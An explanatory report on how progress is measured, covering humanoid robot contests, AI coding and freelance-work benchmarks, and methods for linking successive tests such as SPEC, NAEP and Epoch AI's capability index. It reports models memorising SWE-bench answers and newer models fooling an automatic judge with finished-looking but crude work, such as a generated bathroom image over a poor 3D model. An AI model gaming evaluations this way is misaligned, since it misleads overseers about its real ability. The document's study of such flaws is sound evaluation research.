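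Ding points out that the fastest robots had huge hip and knee motors but lean torsos, small arms and very light shins and feet, because a runner loses energy each time a foot hits the ground. Lighter shins make sense in a robot built for speed, but for a customer who wants boxes carried, the money spent on them goes to tuning the robot to the test, and small arms may even be a disadvantage.

The maker of Tiangong Ultra builds a very different machine for useful work. For the workplace and household contests at the August Games, it entered TianYi 2.0, which has wheels and a torso that moves up and down (Tao, 2026, *Robots make beds, shelve books as China's robot games leave stadium*). The half marathon's rules exclude wheeled robots, so a manufacturer could make great progress in household work with a machine that isn't allowed to enter the race.

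The race therefore measures running and provides some evidence about cooling and durability. Ding goes further, saying that hardware is no longer the limit and that engineers can now concentrate on algorithms. That may be true of legs, but the race did not test the robots' hands.

There is also little real work to compare the race times with. *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026), by the market research firm IDC, calls the race "a key benchmark" for the maturity of the technology. By IDC's own figures, over 85% of the humanoid robots deployed in 2025 went to performances, education, data collection and guided tours. Factories and warehouses had only early pilot projects. Linpack also ranks supercomputers by a task that few users need, but its critics could compare the scores with the speed of working scientific programs. For humanoid robots, the gap between score and usefulness is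 still mostly unmeasured, and so is its growth. The organisers nevertheless promised the 2026 winner industrial orders worth more than 1 million yuan.

### Contests in household and workplace tasks

The organisers of both events have begun to test useful work more directly. The 2026 half marathon had a side contest with 17 challenges, including moving through rubble (Beijing Municipal Government, *Marathon Ahead*, 2026). The August Games had 21 contests based on jobs in factories, hotels, homes and other workplaces. In total, 666 teams from 16 countries entered the Games, up from 280 teams in 2025, but far fewer entered each work contest (Zhang, Tao and Sun, *Games close, China's humanoid robots race on*, 2026).

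In the household contest, 38 teams competed in a Beijing apartment, each able to score up to 300 points. Tidying the living room was worth 75 points, folding clothes 100, and washing and hanging laundry 125. During the chores, a voice told the robot to fetch a parcel, and it had to stop, bring the parcel in and resume its work. Judges deducted points for collisions and dropped items.

More than ten teams entered the hotel contest, in which robots had 30 minutes to move luggage, restock a room and make beds. One task in the restaurant contest was to set a microwave timer to five minutes, and robots lost points if they were more than a minute off. A separate contest for robotic hands included picking up beans with tweezers and connecting flexible cables. Xinhua's *Humanoid robot games put real-world skills to the test* (2026) reports that the organisers consulted businesses before designing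 the tasks.

These contests are much closer than a race to what customers want, but one successful half-hour is weak evidence that a robot is commercially viable. A hotel needs a robot that can make hundreds of beds a week without breaking anything, and at a lower cost than a cleaner. Liu Weiliang, a Beijing official, went too far in telling Xinhua that performance in the contests "provides evidence of commercial viability".

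The household contest had a stricter rule on human help than the half marathon. If anyone intervened, the judges treated the whole run as remote-controlled and halved its score. A robot that earned 240 points with one intervention would get 120, fewer than a robot that earned 140 alone, although a customer with staff nearby might well prefer the first. If the half marathon had applied the same rule, using its own coefficient of 1.2, the help Lightning received after its fall would have raised its time from 50:26 to 60:31. It would have finished behind the remote-controlled robot, and also behind both runners-up if they needed no help.

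### Why laboratories can't easily repeat these tests

Organisers need a measured course and a clock to repeat the half marathon. Folding clothes is much harder to standardise, because a shirt falls into a different heap each time. Its stiffness depends on the fabric and how often it has been washed. The lighting affects the robot's cameras, and a worn rubber fingertip grips differently from a new one. Two laboratories that buy the same shirt and table can still give their robots tasks of different difficulty without noticing.

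Judging adds another source of variation. In the hotel contest, judges considered how smoothly the robot performed, and two people watching the same run may disagree about that. Counting folded shirts is more objective, but someone still has to decide how neat a shirt must be to count.

Physical tests are also slow. If a robot succeeds in 16 of 20 runs, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%. Narrowing this range to four percentage points either way takes about 400 runs. At 30 minutes each, those runs take 200 hours for one robot on one task, and someone has to crumple the shirts again after every run. Software testers can copy the program and run hundreds of trials at once.

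The Games avoid some of these problems by bringing all the robots to the same rooms and judges. This makes the results of one contest reasonably comparable, but each team gets few attempts, and a laboratory that develops a better robot after the event has to wait for the next one. The household contest was first held in 2026, so it has no earlier results to compare with. It could start a record of progress on useful work if the organisers keep the chores, objects and scoring the same in later years, or at least keep some of the old tasks when they add harder ones.

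## Coding and freelance-work tests for AI agents

Software faults are easier to reproduce than physical tasks, so testers can give every AI model the same fault to repair and check the results automatically. Scores on SWE-bench Verified, the best-known test of this kind, rose rapidly from 2024, but faulty tests and leaked answers eventually made further gains hard to interpret. Even before that, project maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed. Newer tests are closer to paid work, and scores on them are also rising fast, but these tests cost more and are harder for outsiders to check.

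All these tests are for agents, which are AI models connected to tools so that they can read files, run commands and correct their own mistakes over many steps.

### How SWE-bench Verified works

Open-source projects publish their code, along with a list of "issues" in which users report faults or request features. To resolve an issue, a programmer submits a change, called a pull request. The project's maintainers review it and often ask for revisions before merging it into the official version.

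SWE-bench, released in 2023, consists of resolved issues from 12 projects in the Python language, each with the human change that resolved it. In one issue, the web framework Django looked up a user in its database even when nobody had entered a username. The human fix was an extra check that stops the log-in early. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the procedure:

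1. The agent receives the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix.
2. It changes the code without seeing the tests.
3. The testers run one set of tests that fails on the old code and should now pass, and another that passed before and should still pass. The second set shows whether the agent broke anything.
4. The agent solves the problem only if every test passes. The metric is the share of problems solved.

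Some of the original problems were unfair because the issue was too vague or the tests required details that nobody could guess. In 2024 OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. That took about 5,100 reviews, but marking a new model's answers afterwards took very little work.

### Scores from 2024 to 2026

The table gives the scores that developers reported for leading models.

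| Date | Model | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | GPT-4o | 33.2% |
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new version) | 49.0% |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 62.3% |
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | 72.5% |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 74.9% |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9% |

The scores are less comparable than they look, because developers ran their models with different agent software. Epoch AI tested several models with the same software, and GPT-5 solved 61 of the 95 problems (64%) from three of the projects, where results were close to those on the whole set. That is about 11 points below OpenAI's 74.9%, a gap almost twice as large as the six points by which the record rose in the following months. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that its own series uses only 484 of the problems and has a break in February 2026, when Epoch AI made major changes to its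 software.

### Faulty tests and leaked answers

When progress slowed, OpenAI investigated whether the models or the test problems were causing the remaining failures. It chose 138 problems that its earlier model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six experienced engineers examined each one. The engineers found serious faults in 82 of the problems (59.4%).

In 49 of the 82 tasks, the tests accepted only one way of writing the solution. For example, one issue was a request for a diagram tool to show more information about the code. The tests required a function named get_annotation, which the issue didn't mention, so a correct solution that used another name failed. In 26 others, the tests checked for things that weren't in the issue. In one case, a programmer had fixed three faults at once and the tests covered all three, but the agent received a description of only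 one.

The 82 faulty problems are 16.4% of the benchmark. A model that solved none of them and all the rest would score 83.6%, so the record of 80.9% was within three points of a practical ceiling. The slowdown in late 2025 is therefore weak evidence that models were improving more slowly.

A model can pass a faulty test if it guesses the right name or remembers it. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One problem's tests required a setting called edit_only that the issue didn't mention, and the model's written reasoning referred to the later version of Django that introduced it. A model that scored 90% on the whole benchmark would have to solve at least 32 of the 82 faulty problems, which would suggest contamination more than skill.

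OpenAI then used GPT-5 to prompt three other models about each problem for up to 15 turns. GPT-5.2 reproduced the Django log-in fix from a fragment of the issue. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced, word for word, a programmer's comment from another fix. Gemini 3 Flash output details of a problem and its solution from the problem's ID number alone.

These examples show that the models had seen some of the answers in training, but not how many points they gained from it. OpenAI concluded that rising scores no longer reflected meaningful improvement in real software development. Its evidence doesn't quite establish that, but its decision to stop reporting the scores was sound, because leading models were a few points apart and nobody could say how much of that gap came from memory. OpenAI had little to lose by dropping a benchmark that a competitor's model led, but Epoch AI, which had no model to promote,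 also labels it "Flawed".

The problem is hard to avoid when benchmarks use material from real projects. After a later audit of coding benchmarks, OpenAI explained that people write issues and tests for colleagues, often during long discussions. These tests check one specific change and may reject other good changes.

### Whether maintainers would accept the changes

Tests can also be too lenient. METR (2026), a research group that measures what AI agents can do, asked four maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 changes written by five models, along with 47 changes written by people that the projects had merged. The maintainers were not told who had written each change.

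The reviewers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, partly because reviewers disagree about style. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate scores 50%. It counted changes that failed the automatic tests as rejected. In a check on 27 issues, the tests had wrongly rejected a good change in only one. OpenAI's much higher figure comes from problems that a strong model kept failing, where faulty tests are bound to be more common.

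| Model | Release | Passed the tests, of 95 problems | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (old version) | June 2024 | 30 | 32% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 51 | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 60 | 63% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 61 | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 63 | 66% |

On average, the models passed the tests on 56% of the problems, but the adjusted acceptance rate was about 32%. Some rejected changes failed to fix the fault or broke other code. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions.

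METR also found that the acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score. It considers this evidence weak because the difference shrinks to 4.1 points among models that led the field at release, and because acceptance rose faster than the score in one of the three projects.

If maintainers keep accepting the same proportion of passing changes, the gap in points between the test score and the acceptance rate widens as scores rise. The test score rose by about 28 points a year across the five models. At a constant ratio of 32 accepted to 56 passing, acceptance would have risen by 16 points a year and the gap would have widened by 12, slightly more than the measured 9.6. Taking the scores literally would have meant overestimating the agents by about three-quarters, but there is no sign that the ratio was falling, whereas it did fall for European cars under the NEDC.

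The score understated the progress from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5. It rose by only three problems, but the newer model's main improvement was in code quality, which the tests don't measure.

METR doesn't conclude that the agents were incapable of acceptable work. Each agent had only one attempt, whereas human programmers usually revise their changes after a review. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the complaints about style.

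### How much time AI saves developers

A programmer might finish an unacceptable change in five minutes or spend an hour checking an acceptable one, so whether a change is acceptable doesn't determine whether it saves time. METR measured time directly in a randomised trial from February to June 2025. Sixteen experienced developers chose 246 tasks in large open-source projects that they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. They took about 20% longer when allowed to use AI, but afterwards believed that AI had saved them about 20%. With so few developers, the true slowdown could have been anywhere from 2% to 39%.

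This result is compatible with real progress on SWE-bench. The trial compared work with and without AI during a single period, so it didn't measure whether better models helped more. Its participants also had less to gain from AI than most programmers, because they already knew the code. In the merge study, by contrast, agents worked alone on small problems, which humans had solved by changing an average of 17 lines.

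METR began a larger trial in August 2025. Returning developers took about 18% less time with AI, and new participants 4% less, though neither result was clearly different from zero. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, explain why these figures are unreliable. More and more developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. A pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour also affected who took part. Some developers ran several agents at once, so nobody could say how long each task took.

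They think the refusals probably made AI look less useful than it was. Suppose AI saves 50% of the time on half of a developer's tasks and 10% on the other half, and all the tasks are equally long. The average saving is 30%. If the developer keeps the first half out of the trial to avoid doing those tasks without AI, the trial will show a saving of 10%.

In METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster. All of them had AI help, from either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot measured how people and models performed together. The newer model saved time on this task, but the speed-up might be quite different on another.

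Faster coding doesn't necessarily mean a company produces more software. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Programmers became more productive, but output rose by less, because code written with agents took longer to review and needed revision more often, and SWE-bench leaves out both review and revision.

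### What 445 benchmarks claim to measure

Many benchmarks share SWE-bench Verified's weaknesses. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the benchmark papers defined what they were trying to measure, but almost half of those definitions were of concepts whose meaning is disputed, such as "reasoning". Two reasoning tests that use different definitions can rank models differently without either being wrong.

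About 27% of the papers used convenience sampling, which means taking tasks that are easy to obtain, such as questions from existing exams. Exam questions written for pupils without calculators use easy numbers, so a model could do well on these questions and still fail with the larger numbers in a company's accounts. Only about 16% of the papers used statistical tests to compare models.

SWE-bench Verified is a convenience sample. It uses public issues that already had a solution and tests, which excludes most commercial software. Django supplied 231 of the 500 problems. A score is good evidence of how well an agent makes small repairs to well-known Python projects, but people have often cited it as a measure of software engineering in general.

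### FrontierCode and the maintainer's standard

FrontierCode includes some of the judgement that SWE-bench leaves out. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, released the first version in June 2026, with 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. According to *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), maintainers of those projects spent more than 40 hours on each task, turning their own standards into a list of criteria.

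Some criteria are "blockers", which a change must meet before a maintainer would merge it. A change that misses any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all the criteria it meets, so a change that meets criteria worth 80% of the total weight scores 80%.

In one task, the maintainer would accept a change only if it sent all of the project's warnings through a single new function. Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line of longer warnings through the function and the rest straight to the screen. An ordinary test of the output would miss this mistake, because users would see the same text. But if the project later redirected its warnings to a file, only the first line of those longer warnings would reach it.

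The graders also address problems with SWE-bench. If a solution uses an unexpected function name, an AI model adapts the tests to it. The agent must write its own tests, which have to fail on the old code to show that they detect the fault. Another AI model judges readability and style.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, describes tasks from more projects than the previous version, with 43% more blockers and human solutions that change 89% more lines on average. Both versions tested the same eight models.

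| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | Rank | FrontierCode 2.0 | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 1 | 45.5% | 1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 2 | 42.8% | 2 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 3 | 23.9% | 6 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 4 | 28.6% | 3 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 5 | 26.3% | 4 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 6 | 24.3% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 7 | 17.7% | 8 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 8 | 19.3% | 7 |

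The top two models kept their places, but the gap between them grew. Opus 5.5 scored 1.2 times as much as Kimi K3 on the old version and 2.6 times as much on the new one. As with ImageNet, how far apart two models appear depends on how hard the test is. Cognition's own model, SWE-2, fell from third to sixth, which is some evidence that the company didn't design the new version to favor it.

In November Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 49.1% for Fable 5.2. This isn't the share of its work that maintainers would accept, because the score gives partial credit for quality. The criteria may also be stricter than the projects' own standards, since in 80% of the tasks Cognition's model solution differs from the change the project merged. METR's maintainers turned down 32% of merged human changes, so a good human programmer might also score well below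 100%. Scoring some human changes by the same criteria would give a useful baseline.

### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index, created by the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, covers much more than code. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* lists 240 projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis; together they took professionals over 6,000 hours and were worth more than $140,000. The median project took about 11.5 hours and paid $200, according to Scale AI. In one project, a client wanted an engagement ring redesigned for a stone of a different shape, with a 3D model and realistic pictures in two colours of gold.

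The agent receives the client's brief and files. Human judges then compare its work with what the professional delivered and decide whether a paying client would find it at least as good. The metric is the share of projects in which they say yes.

| Best result | Projects | Share |
|---|---|---|
| At the launch in October 2025 | 6 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 4.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 38 | 15.8% |
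| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 99 | 41.3% |

The score rose more than 16-fold in about a year, from 6 of 240 projects accepted to 99 (41.3%). That ratio depends heavily on the small starting count: if the judges had accepted two more projects at the launch, the rise would have been about 12-fold. Even so, the increase is far too large to be due to chance. With 240 projects, the 41.3% has a margin of error of about six percentage points either way.

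Some of the improvement came from a better set-up. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Fable 5 had new agent software, control of more than 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours per project. A second agent criticised successive drafts until it approved one or the money ran out, which usually improved the result. The organisers set the limit at $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for the other models, so that most projects would finish without reaching it. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% in this set-up, so the new conditions can't explain all of Fable 5's lead over the older models, unless the larger budget mattered a great deal.

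Whether the changes matter depends on what is being measured. A company deciding what it can now delegate should look at results from the best available set-up, much as TOP500 operators may tune their own machines. Measuring how much the models themselves have improved would require running an old model under the new conditions.

The projects also leave out a large part of most jobs. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect higher scores to go with greater usefulness, but note that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. Completing all 240 projects would not show that an agent could run a freelance design business, because a designer also has to find clients, work out what they want, and deal with the complaint if the ring doesn't fit.

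### What realism costs

FrontierCode and the Remote Labor Index are more realistic but still allow models to be compared, because within one version and one set-up every model gets the same tasks and is judged by the same standard. But this places other burdens on the organisers, and some of the ways they might reduce those burdens would damage the record.

The largest cost is human labour. The 150 tasks in the first FrontierCode took at least 6,000 hours at 40 hours each, or about three years of full-time work. The Remote Labor Index could reuse work that clients had already paid for, but people have to judge every new model's deliverables. One run can also cost up to $36,000 before judging, at $150 per project.

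The Center for AI Safety tried replacing the human judges with an AI model. It adjusted the AI judge to match the human judges' results for four earlier models, then used it to evaluate two new ones.

| | Human judges | Automatic judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The automatic judge ranked the models in nearly the right order but greatly overstated their improvement. Human judges found a 2.5-fold improvement from the earlier models to Opus 4.8, whereas the automatic judge's ratings showed about a sixfold improvement. The newer models were better at producing work that looked finished. In an architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom from an image generator, although its 3D model was crude. A judge has to open the 3D model in the right program to notice this, which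 AI agents still do unreliably. FrontierCode uses an AI model to judge style, so it might have a similar problem, though its blockers and ordinary tests limit the effect.

Expensive tasks also lead to small samples. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 were five projects apart, at 15 and 20, so chance could easily explain which came first. The hardest group in the first version of FrontierCode had 50 tasks. Cognition ran each model five times, which reduces the effect of luck in individual attempts, but the results still cover only those 50 programming tasks.

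Keeping realistic tests secret protects them from contamination but prevents outsiders from checking them. Cognition keeps FrontierCode's tasks private, and Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* labels the benchmark "Not enough info". OpenAI could find the 82 faulty problems in SWE-bench Verified because the problems were public, but that is also how the answers got into the training data. An independent auditor who could see the tasks without publishing them, like the auditors who approve the TPC's database results, would solve much of this problem. An audit would be particularly important for FrontierCode because Cognition sells a competing product.

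Human standards may also drift. METR warns that maintainers could change what they accept as agents write more of their projects' code. They might become stricter because they have more changes to review, or get used to a style they once rejected. A score could then rise or fall without any change in the models. Organisers could detect this by having current judges reassess some old work without telling them when it was made.

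Epoch AI went furthest towards realism by testing models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average against the standards Epoch AI applies to people. A month later, Hong (2026) tested six models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* and found that none met the standard for an employee. Like Weicker's customer testing its own application, Epoch AI can use the results to decide which jobs to hand over, but a law firm or an architect's office would have to write its own tasks.

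## Joining successive tests into one record of progress

A benchmark stops recording progress when models get close to its practical ceiling. AI models reached that point on SWE-bench Verified in less than two years, and Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* puts the usual life of an AI benchmark at one to three years. Organisers then introduce a harder test, whose scores can't be compared directly with the old ones.

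Statisticians can often link two successive tests by using systems or questions common to both to put the scores on one scale. They have done this with tests of processors, schoolchildren and AI models. The resulting records show fairly well when progress sped up or slowed down, but they are much less reliable for measuring total progress. In one case, most of an apparent national decline in reading came from a change of procedure.

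### Rescaling by a ratio

The simplest method is to run several systems on both tests and compare their scores. Danowitz, Kelley and colleagues used it in *CPU DB*, a database of 790 processors, to convert old SPEC scores to the scale of the 2006 suite. For each system with scores on two suites, they divided one score by the other. They then used the geometric mean of these ratios as the conversion factor.

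In a made-up example, three machines take both tests.

| Machine | Old test | New test | New score ÷ old score |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 40 | 10 | 0.25 |
| Q | 50 | 15 | 0.30 |
| R | 80 | 16 | 0.20 |

The factor is ∛(0.25 × 0.30 × 0.20) ≈ 0.247. An older machine that scored 20 on the old test therefore gets 4.9 on the new scale. A later machine that scored 30 on the new test is about 6.1 times as fast, although the two machines were never run on the same test.

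The estimated speedup depends on which machines link the two tests. If only Q had been run on both tests, the later machine would appear 5 times as fast as the older one. With only R, it would appear 7.5 times as fast.

The two Xeon Platinum 8490H servers tested on SPEC's 2017 and 2026 suites give a factor of 419/1,020 ≈ 0.41 for linking the suites, but one pair of results is a poor basis for that link. More pairs should now be available, because in the 2017 suite's last months SPEC published results for it only alongside 2026 suite results for the same configuration. Testers could use different compilers for the two suites, so the ratios will partly reflect differences in software.

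### The chart of processor speed since 1978

The best-known linked record in computing is a chart in computer scientists John Hennessy and David Patterson's textbook. The current version, in the chapter *Fundamentals of Quantitative Design and Analysis* (2026), joins six SPEC suites from 1989 to 2017 using scaling factors from computers rated on two successive suites. It shows speed relative to the VAX-11/780, a minicomputer from 1978. The last column below is calculated from the growth rates.

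| Period | Growth per year | Growth over the period |
|---|---|---|
| 1978–1986 | 25% | 6-fold |
| 1986–2003 | 52% | 1,230-fold |
| 2003–2011 | 23% | 5.2-fold |
| 2011–2015 | 12% | 1.6-fold |
| 2015–2022 | 9% | 1.8-fold |

The textbook gives a total speedup of about 90,000-fold, somewhat less than the product of the rounded rates. No single suite could have covered this range, because a program that ran for an hour on the VAX would take about 0.04 seconds on a modern chip.

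Other people have built similar records from SPEC's integer scores. *A Look Back at Single-Threaded CPU Performance* (2012), based on 5,052 results, estimates that mainstream processors became 28 times as fast between 1996 and 2004, or 52% faster each year, and then improved by 21% a year. This agrees well with the textbook. But Shape of Code's *Relative performance of computers since the 1990s* (2026) finds that performance grew by only about 26% a year in the 1990s. It estimates that the average desktop computer of 2025 is a little over 100 times as fast as that of 1992, whereas the textbook's rates imply about 1,500-fold growth by 2022.

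Part of this difference comes from the choice of machines, since the textbook follows some of the fastest and Shape of Code follows the average. That can't be the whole explanation, because the 2012 analysis also followed mainstream chips. All three records show that growth slowed sharply in the 2000s, so a historian can rely on the slowdown, but any figure for the total is rough.

### How errors add up along the chain

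Processors that do well on one suite don't always do equally well on the next. In *A Detailed Historical and Statistical Analysis of the Influence of Hardware Artifacts*, Wang, Furman and colleagues (2024) tested how well multiplying a machine's old score by a constant factor predicts its new one. They measured this by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

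| Link between suites | R² with a constant factor | R² with a more detailed formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 to 2000 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| 2000 to 2006 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| 2006 to 2017 | 0.83 | 0.80 |

The detailed formula also used the old score itself and features such as clock speed and the number of cores. It did better on two links and worse on the third, and Wang and colleagues decided the gain wasn't worth the effort.

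These figures describe predictions for single machines. A factor averaged over many machines is more precise, because their individual deviations partly cancel. But any remaining error in a factor affects every score converted with it, and errors from several links multiply. Joining six suites takes five links. If each factor is typically off by 10% in a random direction, the whole chain is typically off by about 24% (10% times √5, with compounding). If all five are off by 10% in the same direction, the chain is off by 61% (1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61).

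The errors at successive changeovers are quite likely to run in the same direction, because compiler writers have tuned for the old suite but hardly for its successor. Suppose such tuning raises scores on each suite by 10% over its life. Machines tested on both suites at the changeover get the full 10% on the old suite and nothing on the new one, so the conversion factor comes out about 9% too low. Converting old scores with this factor makes the earliest machines look slower than they were, and the combined record shows 10% too much growth for each suite.

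The choice of programs also affects the scores. Some compilers can spread certain SPEC programs over several processor cores, which makes those programs look much faster. The 2012 analysis left out the six programs that benefited most. Including them would have raised most scores on the 2006 suite by up to 25%, but it would also have raised the factors used to convert older scores, so the trend would have stayed much the same.

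One way to check the joined record is to run the first test on a recent machine. Henning (2021) did this in *How Many VAXes Fit in the Palms of Your Hands?*, using the 1989 suite and one core of an Intel server chip. He had to alter the old source code to make it run properly, and he estimated the core's speed at 17,826 times the VAX's, a fifth of the highest value in the textbook's chart.

The two figures aren't quite comparable. The chart includes results with programs spread over several cores, and it leaves out floating-point programs, which the 1989 suite included. Henning also used a free compiler and, for lack of time, compiled some programs in an older 32-bit mode. The links could still be considerably wrong, but because of these differences his result doesn't show that they are off by a factor of five. Over 43 years, that factor is the difference between growth of 26% and 30% a year.

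### The reading scores of 1986

Links between school tests have to be more precise, because the reading ability of a whole country changes slowly. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) has tested samples of American pupils since 1969. Rothman (1988) reported in *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* that its 1986 reading results showed inexplicably large drops among 9- and 17-year-olds. The assessment's director, Archie Lapointe, said, "This is posing a real mystery here for us." Officials delayed publication of the results by at least four months.

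The drop was implausible partly because it affected 9- and 17-year-olds but not 13-year-olds. *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly* (Beaton, Ferris and colleagues, 1988) reports that 13-year-olds had improved slightly. It is hard to think of anything in American schools that could have harmed the reading of the other two groups within two years without also harming that of 13-year-olds.

NAEP's staff suspected the test because they had changed much of it since 1984. *The 1986 NAEP Design* (Messick, 1985) describes a plan that redefined the age groups and held all testing in the spring instead of at three points in the school year. The plan also covered four subjects, including science and mathematics. Many of the reading questions were the same as in 1984, but they appeared in a different order and among different material.

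Such changes can affect scores even if the wording of the questions stays the same. Suppose 60% of the pupils who reach a question answer it correctly. If 95% of pupils reach it before time runs out, 57% of all pupils get it right. If the question moves towards the end of a section and only 85% reach it, the figure drops to 51%, even though the pupils read just as well.

In 1988, to separate the effect of the test from a real change in reading, NAEP gave one random sample of pupils the 1984 version of the test and another the 1986 version. Random sampling makes the two groups equally good readers on average, so any difference in their scores beyond chance must come from the procedures. If, for example, the first group averaged 290 and the second 283, seven points of an eleven-point drop between 1984 and 1986 would be due to the new procedures and four to a real change in reading.

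Zwick, Beaton and colleagues (1990) concluded in *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* that reading had declined slightly at all three ages between 1984 and 1986 and had returned to its 1984 level by 1988, according to Education Week (1990). Most of the large measured drop probably came from asking the old questions in a new context. They admitted the results were "not fully understood", and NAEP again decided not to publish the 1986 figures.

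The report ended with the maxim "When measuring change, do not change the measure." It also recommended using a new question to measure long-term trends only after the question had appeared in two assessments in a row. Questions that pupils had answered under the same conditions both times would then link the two years.

The episode also damaged confidence in the assessment. A member of a review panel told Education Week (1988) that procedures should be good enough to make even a surprising change believable. A test isn't much use as a record of progress if everyone dismisses its surprising results. In 1986, nobody could have distinguished a real collapse in reading ability from a measurement error without the extra experiment.

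### A frozen test beside a renewed one

A test that never changes becomes outdated as schools change what they teach. NAEP has to measure change while keeping up with new curricula and better testing methods, which Zwick (1992) described as one of its basic dilemmas.

NAEP responded by running two tests. The long-term trend test keeps old questions and procedures, while the main test follows current ideas about what pupils should learn. This is similar to the two fuel-economy numbers in the United States, except that NAEP must test a separate sample of pupils for each test. That is expensive, and the two tests can show different trends because they measure somewhat different skills.

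In 2004 NAEP updated even the frozen test, replacing outdated material and beginning to allow extra help for pupils with disabilities. This time it gave the old and new versions side by side to measure the effect of the changes.

An unchanged test keeps results comparable over time only if someone keeps paying to run it, and the record from NAEP's trend test has become sparser. NAEP last gave the test to 9-year-olds in early 2022 and to 13-year-olds that autumn. The most recent results for 17-year-olds are from 2012, because the pandemic prevented the 2020 test and in February 2025 the Education Department cancelled the next one.

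### Ability minus difficulty

Rescaling by a ratio suits speeds, which have no upper limit, but it fails for percentages. Suppose model A solves 73% of an old test and 27% of a new one, a ratio of 0.37. If model B solves 73% of the new test, dividing by 0.37 gives it almost 200% on the old one.

Item response theory, which psychologists developed for school tests, avoids this problem. It assumes that the chance of success depends on the test-taker's ability minus the difficulty of the question. In the simplest version,

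chance of success = 1/(1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

If ability equals difficulty, the chance is 1/(1 + 1) = 50%. One more point of ability raises it to 73%, two points to 88% and three to 95%. The chance gets closer to 100% but never exceeds it.

We can treat each test in the example as a set of equally difficult questions and set the difficulty of the old test at 0. Model A solves 73% of the old test, so its ability is 1. Because A also took the new test, we can place both tests on the same scale. A solves only 27% of the new test, so its ability is 1 below that test's difficulty, which must be 2. Model B solves 73% of the new test, so its ability is 3. We can therefore predict that B would solve 95% of the old test, even if B never takes it.

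Real links use many test-takers and questions, and a computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. NAEP also uses item response theory. Its documentation, *Context Effects*, connects the reading anomaly to the method's assumption that a question is equally difficult wherever it appears in a booklet and however much time pupils have. That assumption is never exactly true. The resulting errors may be harmless when comparing pupils within one year, but they can be unacceptably large when measuring small changes over time.

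### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI applies this theory to AI benchmarks. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) treats each AI model as a pupil and each benchmark as a question on which it can get partial credit. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula

expected score = 1/(1 + e^−α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope, which determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. The data consists only of benchmark scores. To fix the scale, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

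WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21, so comparing them shows the effect of the slope. The last two rows are calculated from the formula.

| Capability (ECI) | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 166 | 84% | 98.7% |
| 174 | 91% | 99.8% |

ARC-AGI separates models with capability scores of 140 and 150 very well, but it is saturated at higher levels, where an eight-point difference in capability changes the ARC-AGI score by about one percentage point. Harder benchmarks are needed to distinguish the newest models. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its benchmark scores are between 10% and 90%, because scores outside that range contain little information.

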